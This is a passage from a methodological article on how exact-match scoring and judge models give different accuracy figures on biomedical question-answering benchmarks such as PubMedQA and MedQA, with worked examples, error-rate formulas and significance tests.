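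The strict prompt rejects "pneumonia" because it is only a broader category than the reference diagnosis. Under the DrugAudit prompt, a judge would most naturally score the same answer Partial, because it covers a correct part of the reference. The strict prompt accepts an answer that is more specific than the reference, such as the right diagnosis with the bacterium added. The DrugAudit verdict on that answer depends on whether the judge considers the bacterium a correct extra fact or an invented one.

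Suppose a model gives ten answers. Six are clearly right, two are clearly wrong, and two are "pneumonia" where the reference is "pneumococcal pneumonia". The strict prompt gives these answers 6/10, or 60%. The DrugAudit prompt gives them (6 + 2 × ½)/10, or 70%. The CareQA prompt in *Medmarks* allows reasonable generalisations that still answer the question, so it could give them 80%.

None of these rules is right for every question. The bacterium matters if the answer will guide the choice of antibiotic, but not if the question is only whether the patient has pneumonia or heart failure. Even with the strict prompt, the judge will accept "pneumococcal pneumonia" when the reference is just "pneumonia" and the case points to a different bacterium, because the judge is not given the case.

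Some judge prompts have no suitable verdict for a partly correct answer. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), a study of clinical questions in Brazilian Portuguese, defines a correct diagnosis as "identical or clinically equivalent" to the reference and an incorrect one as wrong or unrelated. If the reference names a specific type of pneumonia, the answer "pneumonia" arguably fits neither definition.

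### Binary verdicts, partial credit and ratings

DrugAudit's published counts show how much the treatment of Partial can matter. Both of its judges gave readable verdicts on 2,467 answers from DrugClaw-linear. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct marked 1,497 of them Yes, 238 Partial and 732 No. The other judge, gpt-oss-120b, marked 1,291 Yes, 222 Partial and 954 No. Those counts give three possible scores for each judge:

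| Judge | Only Yes counts | Partial counts half | Partial counts in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 60.7% | 65.5% | 70.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.3% | 56.8% | 61.3% |

Changing how Partial answers are counted moves the score by up to 10 points, slightly more than changing the judge does. Wang and colleagues use the middle column, which gives Partial answers half credit, so a model whose answers were all Partial would score 50%. Only the outer two columns show the share of answers accepted. Calculating a gap therefore requires first deciding whether a Partial answer counts as accepted.

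Half a point also means different things in different studies. In DrugAudit, an answer with a minor factual error can get half a point. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which compares answers to patients' questions with a physician's reply, gives half a point only to a relevant answer with no factual errors and exactly one listed fault, such as a missing recommendation or safety warning. An answer missing both doesn't clearly fit any of the three grades.

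Ratings differ even more from accuracy, because they measure how good an answer is, not whether it is right. *HealMed* (2026) rates completeness from 1 to 5. An answer can earn a 5 without every detail in the reference if the missing ones aren't needed. A 3 means the answer is partly correct but leaves out useful information. Converting that 3 to 60% doesn't mean the answer is right 60% of the time.

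An average rating on a scale from 1 to 10 cannot be converted into an accuracy figure without the individual ratings and a stated pass mark. Suppose a judge model rates ten answers from each of two models. Model A gets a 7 for every answer, while model B gets six 10s, two 3s and two 2s. Both average 7, which a report might present as 70%. If an answer needs at least 6 to pass, A scores 100% and B scores 60%. If it needs at least 8, A scores 0% and B still scores 60%.

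The rescaling formula also affects the score. Dividing the rating by 10 gives a worthless answer, rated 1, a score of 10% and an answer rated 7 a score of 70%. The formula (rating − 1)/9 gives them 0% and 67%.

### Embedding similarity

Researchers sometimes compare meanings without a judge model by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness for two embeddings *u* and *v* is cosine similarity:

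similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The similarity score is at most 1, and a program counts two answers as the same if their score exceeds a chosen threshold. Byun and colleagues use a threshold of 0.85 to group a model's repeated answers to the same question when they look for signs of invented content. They use a judge model to measure accuracy.

Embedding similarity takes little compute and is repeatable, but it cannot follow instructions. It also gives the same value whichever text comes first, so a single threshold cannot accept "pneumococcal pneumonia" for "pneumonia" and reject the reverse, as the strict prompt does. Texts on the same topic tend to have similar embeddings even when they contradict each other, so "HER2-positive" and "HER2-negative" may well score above the threshold. A judge model can also make this mistake, but its prompt can include an instruction to avoid it.

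## How the errors of each metric produce the gap

Exact match and a judge model each accept or reject an answer, so any answer has one of four outcomes. Take a model that writes 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct. Exact match accepts 420 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The judge model accepts 665 of the correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones. Suppose also that the judge accepts every answer that exact match accepts. The counts are then:

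| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match accepts | *a* = 420 (all correct) | *c* = 0 | 420 |
| Exact match rejects | *b* = 275 (245 correct, 30 wrong) | *d* = 305 (35 correct, 270 wrong) | 580 |
| Total | 695 | 305 | 1,000 |

Judge accuracy is (*a* + *b*)/*n*, or 69.5%, and exact-match accuracy is (*a* + *c*)/*n*, or 42.0%. Subtracting the second from the first removes *a* and leaves (*b* − *c*)/*n*, the gap formula given earlier, which is 27.5 points here.

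Of the 27.5-point gap, 24.5 points come from correct answers that exact match rejected and 3 from wrong answers that the judge accepted. The gap doesn't include the 35 correct answers that both methods rejected. Both can reject a correct answer when the reference leaves out a valid alternative. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that judges given only the reference tend to mark down correct answers it omits, and that averaging several judges doesn't help because they all make the same mistake.

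The gap can also be near zero when the two methods disagree on individual answers, because errors in opposite directions can nearly cancel in the total. In *ReCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about real estate, the two scores differed by less than 0.4 points for each of four models. Yet the judge rejected some correct lists because the items were in a different order, and it accepted some lists when the question asked for a count.

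### From error rates to scores

A metric's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. True accuracy is the share of answers that really are correct. Together they determine the score a metric gives on average:

score = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the correct answers that the metric accepts, and the second counts the wrong answers that it accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to judge models, but it holds for any metric that accepts or rejects each answer. In the example, exact match has a sensitivity of 420/700, or 60%, and a specificity of 100%. The judge has a sensitivity of 665/700, or 95%, and a specificity of 270/300, or 90%.

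exact match = 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0 = 42.0%

judge = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 69.5%

The judge gets 65 verdicts wrong, but its score is only half a percentage point below the true 70% because its 35 false rejections and 30 false acceptances nearly cancel out.

Now give the same two metrics 1,000 answers from a weaker model that gets only 400 right:

exact match = 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0 = 24.0%

judge = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 44.0%

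The judge's score is now 4 points too high. Its error rates haven't changed, but there are more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, so it accepts 60 wrong answers and rejects 20 correct ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low accuracies and understates high ones. The switch occurs at a true accuracy of (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)], which is 0.10/0.15, or 66.7%, for this judge. The table shows the pattern at four levels of true accuracy.

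| True accuracy | Exact match | Judge | Judge's error (points) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0% | 27.0% | +7.0 | 15.0 |
| 40% | 24.0% | 44.0% | +4.0 | 20.0 |
| 70% | 42.0% | 69.5% | −0.5 | 27.5 |
| 90% | 54.0% | 86.5% | −3.5 | 32.5 |

The gap more than doubles from the first row to the last, even though neither metric changes, so a large gap is not a sign of a lenient judge. If anything, the smallest gap in the table is the most suspect, because false acceptances account for 8 of its 15 points but only 1 of the 32.5 points in the last row.

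The same inflation of weak models' scores appears in real data. In the trivia data of Thakur and colleagues, Llama-3 8B, acting as judge, scored the chat version of Llama-2 7B at 73.25%, about 17 points above the 56% given by human graders. It scored GPT-4 Turbo at 97.25%, only about 6 points above the human score of 91.5%. GPT-4 Turbo had few wrong answers for a lenient judge to accept.

Errors also shrink the differences between models. Models with true accuracies of 40% and 70% are 30 points apart, but the measured difference is 25.5 points with the judge and 18 with exact match. Each metric multiplies the true difference by its Youden's index (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.85 for the judge and 0.60 for exact match. Both metrics still rank the two models correctly, but this is only guaranteed if each metric's error rates are the same for both models.

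### A 41-point gap on clinical notes

The clinical-notes study by Ali and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its low exact-match scores, is a biomedical example of a very large gap. The study used 1,000 questions, five about each of 200 patients who had had weight-loss surgery. For each question, the system searched the patient's notes and passed ten passages to the model Qwen3-8B, which wrote the answer. In the better of two versions, a second model trained on biomedical searches reranked the passages by relevance before Qwen3-8B received them.

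Qwen3-8B was also the judge. It received the question, the reference answer and two answers, one written with the notes and one without, in an order that hid which was which. To pass, a closed-ended answer had to give the requested fact, in any equivalent wording or units. An open-ended answer had to contain the essential information without material errors.

| Answers (with reranking) | Number | Exact match | Judge accuracy | Gap (points) |
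|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 8.0% | 48.6% | 40.6 |
| Open-ended | 500 | 1.8% | 51.8% | 50.0 |
| Closed-ended | 500 | 14.2% | 45.4% | 31.2 |

Ali and colleagues don't publish the two-by-two table for these answers, but the totals limit what it can contain. Exact match accepted 80 answers and the judge 486, so *b* − *c* is 406. Since *c* can't exceed 80, the judge accepted between 406 and 486 answers that exact match rejected.

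Nobody knows how many of those were right, because no human checked the judge. Qwen3-8B even did the quality check on the questions. According to the formula, a judge with the error rates in the worked example would report 48.6% if about 45% of the answers were correct. If that judge accepted 30% of wrong answers instead of 10%, it would report the same score with only about 29% correct. Experts would need to grade a sample of the answers to distinguish between these possibilities.

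There is some evidence that the judge's figure is the more accurate of the two. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) compared several automatic scoring methods with a person's marks on answers to 300 trivia questions. Exact match was in the worst group, and two judge models were in the best, including one with only 8 billion parameters. But trivia answers are short, and neither judge scored only its own answers.

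Qwen3-8B's answers without any notes serve as a rough control. Exact match gave them 0.0% and the judge 6.4%. The judge's total was stable, at 6.3% in a second run on the same stored answers. The low score shows that the judge doesn't accept everything. However, the prompt instructed the model to reply "Insufficient information" when it lacked support for an answer, so most of these answers were presumably refusals, which are much easier to reject than a plausible wrong dose or date.

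The two metrics rank the question types differently by difficulty. Closed-ended questions look much easier than open-ended ones by exact match (14.2% against 1.8%), but slightly harder by judge score (45.4% against 51.8%). The exact-match difference mostly reflects the prompt's instruction to give longer answers to open-ended questions. The difference in judge scores is harder to interpret because the judge applied different rules to the two types.

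### Why the metrics can rank models differently

If exact match accepts no wrong answers, a model's score is its true accuracy times exact match's sensitivity, which is the share of the model's correct answers that exact match accepts. That sensitivity depends heavily on how the model writes. Rabow, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SMMILE* on 111 problems about medical images, with worked examples in the prompt. They scored the responses by exact match and with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Two clinicians also marked each response, and they almost always agreed.

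| Model | Exact match | Judge accuracy | Clinicians | Exact match ÷ clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 30.5% | 40.7% | 33.3% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% | 49.9% | 43.2% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.6% | 36.2% | 44.1% | 6% |

The last column gives exact match's estimated sensitivity, assuming it accepted no wrong answers. It ranges from 92% for Llama to 6% for Claude. Llama probably copied the style of the example answers, while the other two models answered in their own words. Exact match therefore scores Llama almost 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although the clinicians rated Llama 10 points lower.

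With only 111 problems, the clinicians' 10-point lead for GPT-4o over Llama has a margin of error of about 13 points, so GPT-4o may not be better. That still rules out a 22-point lead for Llama. The judge also ranks GPT-4o above Llama, but it ranks Claude last of the three, while the clinicians rank it first. Of the differences behind that disagreement, only the judge's 14-point lead for GPT-4o over Claude is larger than its margin of error, and only just. The clinicians scored those two models less than a point apart.

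Exact match produced a similar error on Thakur and colleagues' trivia questions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 58.25% and the base version of Llama-2 70B scored 63.75% under exact match, whereas human graders gave them 91.5% and 83.75%.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it scores. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. As a result, it scored Gemma at 69.9% and Qwen at 82.6%, which put Gemma 12.7 points behind when it was actually 4.8 points ahead.

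The 95% confidence interval for that deficit ran from 7.9 to 17.3 points, so the wrong conclusion looked statistically secure. Adding questions would have made it look more secure, because this kind of interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test questions but not for the judge's bias. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made the same mistake.

Fiedler's judges had no reference answer, which makes the task harder and probably made their errors larger than those of a judge model as defined here. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related bias that arises when the judge's own answers serve as the key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it shared some of their mistakes, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A reference answer should reduce both problems, but the remaining errors may still affect some models more than others.

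### Separating reversals from sampling noise

McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether two methods' scores on the same answers differ by more than chance. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare two ways of scoring one model. The test looks only at the answers on which the methods disagree:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the two metrics were equally likely to be the one that accepts when they disagree, χ² would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. In the clinical-notes study, *b* − *c* is 406 and *b* + *c* is at most 566, so χ² is at least 289. The test treats all 1,000 answers as independent, which isn't quite right with five questions per patient, but no reasonable adjustment would make a gap of this size disappear. A significant result shows that the metrics behave differently but doesn't show which one is right.

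The same test can compare two systems under one metric, with *b* and *c* counting the questions that only one system gets right. Reranking the passages raised overall accuracy under the judge model from 44.8% to 48.6%. The verdict changed from wrong to right on 123 questions and from right to wrong on 85, which gives a χ² of 6.6. Ali and colleagues resampled whole patients to allow for related questions, and their 95% interval for the gain was 1.1 to 6.5 points. Overall accuracy also rose under exact match, from 6.2% to 8.0%.

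They disagree on the open-ended half:

| Open-ended questions | Without reranking | With reranking | Change in answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 49.6% (248 of 500) | 51.8% (259 of 500) | +11 |
| Exact match | 2.4% (12 of 500) | 1.8% (9 of 500) | −3 |

Neither change is convincing. The evidence for a real fall in exact match would be strongest if three questions were lost and none gained, but even if gains and losses were equally likely, three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time. Ali and colleagues give no separate interval for the judge's results on open-ended questions. If verdicts changed as often there as in the whole set, about 104 changed, and chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about 10. Both results are best read as near zero, despite their opposite signs.

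In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, Buskila compared four small open models and GPT-4.1-nano on consumer health questions from two datasets. MedQuAD comes from US National Institutes of Health websites, and MedicationQA covers questions about drugs. Each model answered 50 questions from each dataset ten times. None of the 5,000 responses matched its reference answer exactly, so every model scored 0 on exact match and the metric couldn't rank them.

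Token F1, the word-overlap score, does separate the models, but it often ranks them differently from the judge. The judge, gpt-oss:20b, rated each response from 0 to 1 for correctness and safety. On MedicationQA, Llama 3.1 8B tied for first by token F1 and came last by the judge's ratings. The next table shows three pairs of models that the two metrics rank in opposite orders. A positive number means that Llama scored higher. The approximate 95% margins are calculated from the published intervals, treating the two models' scores as independent.

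| Comparison | Difference in token F1 | Difference in judge score |
|---|---|---|
| MedQuAD: Llama 3.1 8B minus Gemma 3 12B | +0.049 ± 0.031 | −0.015 ± 0.126 |
| MedQuAD: Llama 3.1 8B minus GPT-4.1-nano | +0.021 ± 0.034 | −0.168 ± 0.108 |
| MedicationQA: Llama 3.1 8B minus Gemma 3 12B | +0.024 ± 0.035 | −0.135 ± 0.127 |

In each row, only one of the two differences is larger than its margin. Llama's wording on MedQuAD was clearly closer to the references than Gemma's, but the judge scores showed no clear difference in quality between them. GPT-4.1-nano's judge score was clearly higher than Llama's, but their token F1 scores were too close to separate. In the third row, the difference in judge scores barely exceeds its margin, which is weak evidence when there were several pairs to choose from. None of the three rows establishes a reversal, which would require both metrics to separate the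 models and rank them in opposite orders.

These margins are probably wider than necessary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference question by question, because the same questions are usually hard for both models and that shared variation then cancels. Buskila's ten runs per question reduce the randomness in each model's score on a question, but their benefit is limited because there are still only 50 questions, and the published intervals are correctly calculated with the question as the unit.

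The intervals also don't account for any consistent bias in the judge, which no human checked in this study either. When Buskila had the judge mark a subset of responses five times, its scores were very consistent on MedQuAD (a reliability of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) but less so on MedicationQA (0.69). Consistent scores can still be wrong, and a sound answer can score badly because it doesn't match the reference. One MedicationQA question is whether the sedative alprazolam can lower blood pressure. According to the reference answer, it worked as well as a standard blood pressure drug in certain emergency patients. Gemma 3 4B answered yes and averaged 0.83. GPT-4.1-nano answered that alprazolam is not normally used or recommended to treat high blood pressure, which is sound advice, but averaged 0.04. With only 50 questions, this one shifts the difference between the two models' average scores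 by 0.016.

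## PubMedQA and answers with a fixed set of labels

The large gaps reported so far come from answers that a model can word in many ways. PubMedQA has only three reference labels (yes, no and maybe), so there are no synonyms for exact match to miss. But if the response is a paragraph, exact match still needs an extractor to turn it into one of those labels, whereas a judge model does this while checking the response against the reference.

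If the extractor and the judge read the same label from a response, they give it the same score. The gap can therefore come only from responses they read differently, and it cannot exceed the share of such responses. Suppose a model answers the 500 test questions with these results:

| Responses | Number | Exact match accepts | Judge accepts | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
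| Both methods read the same label | 450 | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| The extractor finds no label | 20 | 0 | 16 | +3.2 |
| The extractor reads "maybe", the judge reads "yes" | 30 | 9 | 18 | +1.8 |
| Total | 500 | 369 (73.8%) | 394 (78.8%) | +5.0 |

Most of this 5-point gap comes from parse failures, which a better extractor would remove. The rest comes from hedged answers, which can widen or narrow the gap depending on which method labels them "maybe". If the judge labeled them "maybe" and the extractor labeled them "yes", the third row would contribute −1.8 points and the gap would shrink to 1.4 points.

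This assumes that the judge grades only the label. Jin warns in the blog post mentioned earlier that models can pick the right option for flawed reasons. Exact match accepts such a response, but a judge told to reject any substantive error would mark it wrong, pushing the gap below zero.

### "A benefit is suggested, but larger trials are needed"

Suppose a question asks whether a drug shortens hospital stays, and a model replies with the sentence in the heading above. Its score depends on how the scorer reads it:

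| Reading | Reference "yes" | Reference "maybe" |
|---|---|---|
| The extractor finds none of the three words | 0 | 0 |
| The judge reads it as "yes" | 1 | 0 |
| The judge reads it as "maybe" | 0 | 1 |
| A lenient judge accepts any label that roughly fits | 1 | 1 |

Many people would call this answer a "maybe", but the rules that Jin and colleagues used to label PubMedQA favour "yes". They note that, strictly speaking, "maybe" would be right for most research questions, because a finding nearly always has exceptions. To keep the task from becoming trivial, they chose "yes" whenever a paper's results point that way, and "no" if the treated and untreated groups did not differ significantly. They reserved "maybe" for two situations:

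- The paper describes some conditions in which the answer is true and others in which it is false.
- The question asks about several things, and the answer is true for only some of them.

A call for larger trials is neither of these. The same rule applies to the statin question described earlier. Its label is "yes", although its stored conclusion is only that the therapy "seems to" reduce the arrhythmia.

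The last row of the table is the most worrying. A judge may accept the sentence when the label is "yes", because it reports a benefit, and also when the label is "maybe", because it expresses doubt. A model that hedged like this on every question could then score 66.2%, the combined share of "yes" and "maybe" labels, without committing to an answer.

A simple fix is to have the judge label the response before it is given the reference label, and have a program compare the two labels. The judge then acts as a classifier with three classes, plus a fourth for unclear responses. This is exact match with a language model as the extractor. The judge needs the labelling rules, because without them it will apply its own definition of "maybe".

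The judge model should not be asked which label is medically right, because it would then be answering the question itself. De Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) gave judges this kind of task in *Beyond Correctness*, where they chose between a right and a wrong PubMedQA label. A judge's score on that task does not show how well it would read a label off someone else's response.

### Where the labels come from

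Jin and colleagues discarded 1,091 of the 2,173 article titles they looked at because they could not be answered with yes, no or maybe. Two medical students then labelled the remaining questions separately, the first after reading the full abstract and the second after reading it without its conclusion. If they chose the same label, it became the reference. If not, they discussed the question and dropped it if they still disagreed.

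On the test set, the first student's original labels matched the final ones 90.4% of the time, and the second student's matched 78.0%. Later papers cite the 78.0% as human performance, and Nananukul and Kejriwal list it as "Human (expert)", but it is one medical student's score against labels that the same student helped decide.

The 90.4% figure is more relevant to scoring, because the first student only had to decide which label a written conclusion supported, much as an extractor or judge must do with a hedged response. That student's choice still differed from the final label on 48 of the 500 questions. Most model responses are easier to read because they state the label outright, but a response written like a paper's conclusion may not be.

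Jin and colleagues estimate that as few as 1% of the final labels are wrong. The students' error rates were 9.6% and 22%, so if their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 2% of questions. The researchers assume that in those cases the students would choose the same wrong label about half the time. But the students' mistakes were probably not independent, since an ambiguous question can easily mislead two people in the same way.

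More recent evidence suggests that well over 1% of the labels are at least disputable. Nananukul and Kejriwal found 42 PubMedQA questions (8.4%) that all twelve models in their main comparison got wrong, compared with 0.9% of MedQA questions. Some of these depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". For example, one asks whether counting ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of IVF better than age and the hormone FSH do. The label is "maybe", but all twelve models answered "yes". The question contains two comparisons, so the second rule for "maybe" may explain the label. Another asks whether the Barthel index, a score of everyday functioning, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The label is "yes", but all twelve answered "no".

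Models trained on similar text can share a mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the 107 questions that all twelve models missed across four benchmarks, including the 42 from PubMedQA, but no clinician reviewed them. Claude flagged 65 of the reference answers, but only 18 as plainly wrong. It judged nearly all the others ambiguous or no more defensible than another answer. For *Medmarks*, a practising physician reviewed samples from PubMedQA and three other datasets and also found many malformed or ambiguous questions.

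A disputed label usually does not create a gap between the exact-match and judge scores. If the reference is "maybe" and the response is a clear "yes", both methods mark it wrong and both scores fall by the same amount. Close agreement between the scores therefore does not show that the labels are right. A gap can appear if the judge relies on its own knowledge instead of the reference, as GPT-4o often did in the swapped-reference test described earlier. Such a judge might mark the "yes" correct, perhaps rightly, which would raise its score above the exact-match score.

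Accuracy is also a poor measure of how a model handles "maybe", because a model that never gives that answer can still score 89%. Jin and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Each label's F1 score combines the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct with the share of that label's questions that the model finds. Always answering "yes" gets 55.2% accuracy but only 23.7% macro-F1 on the expert-labelled questions. Scores on the automatically generated questions are not comparable, because 92.8% of those labels are "yes" and none are "maybe".

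### Accuracy in 2026

In runs from September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal measured label accuracy between 74.8% and 81.6% for fourteen models on the 500 test questions. The table shows five of these models, with their multiple-choice scores on MedQA for comparison.

| Model | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 81.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.0% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.8% | 67.5% |
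| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.0% | 94.4% |
| MedGemma 4B | 74.8% | 85.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, is 27 points behind GPT-5.6 Luna on MedQA but level with it on PubMedQA. Progress has also been slow. GPT-4 had already scored 81.2% in 2023. A majority vote of twelve models reached only 82.2%, which suggests that they tend to miss the same questions. Disputed labels are probably part of the reason, although some questions may simply be hard.

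With 500 questions, each score has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points, so most of these models are hard to tell apart. A 5-point gap like the one in the worked example would be small beside the 41 points on clinical notes. But the best and worst of the fourteen models are less than 7 points apart, so a different extractor could easily change their order.

Nananukul and Kejriwal left PubMedQA out of their test without answer options because hiding its options changes nothing. However, they write that including PubMedQA would shrink the average fall in accuracy from 31.3 to 25.4 points, which doesn't quite fit this account. If hiding the options had made no difference on PubMedQA, the average fall would be 26.2 points. A fall of 25.4 implies that accuracy on PubMedQA rose by about 5 points. They report no such rise, and the figure may be left over from an earlier analysis. Even if it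 is real, it would combine a format effect with a change of metric.

No published study seems to score the same PubMedQA responses by both exact match and a judge model, so the size of the gap between the two scores on this dataset is unknown. A few points is a reasonable guess for a model that states its label clearly. A bad extractor could make the gap far larger, as shown by Phi-4-reasoning-plus's score of zero on true/false questions.

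### Scoring the written conclusion

Researchers can also score free text against PubMedQA's other reference answer, the written conclusion. Exact match is useless here because no model is likely to reproduce a whole passage. Word overlap can be badly misleading. The stored conclusion for the statin question is "Our study indicated that preoperative statin therapy seems to reduce AF development after CABG" (AF is atrial fibrillation and CABG is bypass surgery). Changing "seems to" to "does not" reverses the finding but still gives a token F1 of 0.86. A correct paraphrase, "Patients given statins before bypass surgery had less atrial fibrillation afterwards", scores 0.00.

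Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentBoard*, used both references. They sampled 200 PubMedQA questions and tested several ways of prompting the model DeepSeek-V3. In one condition it chose a label, and they measured accuracy. In the other it wrote a free-form answer, which a judge model rated from 1 to 10 for semantic correctness, clinical relevance and factual consistency. They rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 100 and printed them in the same table as the accuracy figures:

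| Method | Label accuracy (%) | Rescaled judge rating |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked directly | 80.60 | 91.23 |
| Two worked examples in the prompt | 77.45 | 89.35 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 83.30 | 83.59 |
| MedAgents (several agents discuss the question) | 83.85 | 81.63 |
| MDAgents (several agents, with roles and checks) | 77.20 | 62.54 |

The differences between the two columns (second minus first), +10.6 for the direct question and −14.7 for MDAgents, do not measure a gap between scoring methods, because the columns come from different prompts and therefore from different responses. The columns also measure different things. A rescaled score of 91.23 is an average rating of a little over 9 out of 10, not a percentage of right answers.

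The two measures also rank the methods differently. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised label accuracy by 2.7 points, which is within the margin of error for 200 questions, but lowered the judge rating by 7.6 points, which is well outside it. MedAgents had the highest label accuracy of the nine language-model methods that Zhu and colleagues tested, but came seventh by judge rating. Across all nine, the rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.05, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. As this study measured them, choosing the correct label and writing a conclusion that the judge rates highly appear to be different skills.

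In *MedConclusion*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied the same writing task on a much larger scale, with a collection of 5.7 million PubMed abstracts. They gave models the abstracts without their conclusions and had GPT-5.4-mini compare each generated conclusion with the original, using five scores from 0 to 100. On a sample of 30,000 abstracts, GPT-5.4 scored highest on all five, but it averaged only 73.2 for similarity of meaning. DeepSeek-V3, a much older model, had received 91 from the judge in *MedAgentBoard*. The abstracts, judges and instructions all differed, so these scores don't show which model writes better conclusions, and a score of 73 or 91 means little without the rating instructions.

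These ratings also separate models poorly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.5 for similarity of meaning, less than 3 points behind GPT-5.4. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on word overlap, perhaps partly because its conclusions were closer in length to the originals. Switching to a second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, changed the scores substantially.

The judge's scores partly reflect how closely a model follows the conventions of a conclusion. When Li, Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for a summary of the same abstracts instead, similarity of meaning fell by only 1 point, but the score for consistent numbers fell from 88 to 66. The summaries tended to include different details from the published conclusions, and the judge could not check them because it had only the two conclusions. A figure copied correctly from the abstract could therefore lower a model's score if the published conclusion left it out.

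## MedQA and exam questions without answer options

Hiding the answer options matters much more on MedQA than on PubMedQA, because the model has to produce the right answer instead of recognising it. Three recent studies tried this, and their scores for the same model differ by more than 20 points, mostly because they obtained and marked the free-text answers differently.

### Three scores called MedQA accuracy

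"MedQA accuracy" can refer to at least three things:

- Letter accuracy: the model sees the four options and picks one, and a program compares its letter with the stored letter. This is the usual score.
- Option-text accuracy: a program compares the model's answer, as a string, with the text of the right option.
- Open judge accuracy: the model sees only the question, and a judge model compares its free answer with the text of the right option.

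If a model can see the options, it scores about as well when it has to write the text of the answer as when it has to give the letter, because it only has to copy an option. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, asked eleven models for the text of the right option instead of its letter. Average accuracy on MedQA fell only from 73.3% to 70.5%.

String comparison is unreliable without the answer options. One MedQA question describes a 4-year-old boy who has vomiting and bloody diarrhoea for several days, then develops weak, tingling legs and poor knee reflexes. This suggests Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can follow a gut infection. The correct option for the most likely laboratory finding is "Increased cerebrospinal fluid protein with normal cell count", which doctors call albuminocytologic dissociation. The table shows four possible free-text answers scored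 by hand, using SQuAD normalisation for the string metrics.

| Model's answer | Truth | Exact match | Token F1 | Correct judge verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased cerebrospinal fluid protein with normal cell count | correct | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Elevated CSF protein with a normal white cell count | correct | 0 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Albuminocytologic dissociation | correct | 0 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Increased cerebrospinal fluid protein with increased cell count | wrong | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |

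A model passes exact match only if it produces the same eight words in the same order. The expert's term scores zero on both string metrics, while the wrong answer, which would suggest an infection such as meningitis, has the second-highest token F1.

Exact match doesn't work when the correct option is long. In the three exam collections that Nananukul and Kejriwal used, 56 of the correct options have at least 13 words. Twelve models wrote about 670 free answers to those questions, and none shared a run of 13 words with the correct option, so exact match would have scored them all 0.

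### How far accuracy falls without options

Nananukul and Kejriwal measured an average fall from 82.3% to 50.9% across three exam collections. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedBullets contains practice cases for the later stages of the US licensing exam.

| Collection | Questions | Letter accuracy | Open judge accuracy | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 |
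| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 76.3% | 40.7% | 35.6 |
| MedBullets | 303 | 78.0% | 49.6% | 28.4 |
| All | 2,576 | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 |

All twelve models did worse without the answer options. Their overall scores fell by between 23.9 points (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 40.0 points (MedGemma 4B, a small Google model trained further on medical data).

A harsh judge could have exaggerated the 31-point fall, but probably not by much. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received the question, the text of the right option and the model's answer. A veterinarian reviewed 25 of its rejections and agreed with all of them. With a sample that small, as many as 11% of the judge's rejections could be wrong. It rejected about 49% of the answers, so wrong rejections could account for at most 5 or 6 of the 31 points. This estimate takes the answer key as the standard, so it doesn't cover good answers that the key leaves out.

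There is also direct evidence that MedQA's options help models find the right answer. When Cocchieri and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the options without the question, it chose the right one 44.1% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. In another test, they kept the question but replaced the right option with "None of the provided options". GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, although the questions were medically no harder. Some of that fall may come from a bias against picking such an option.

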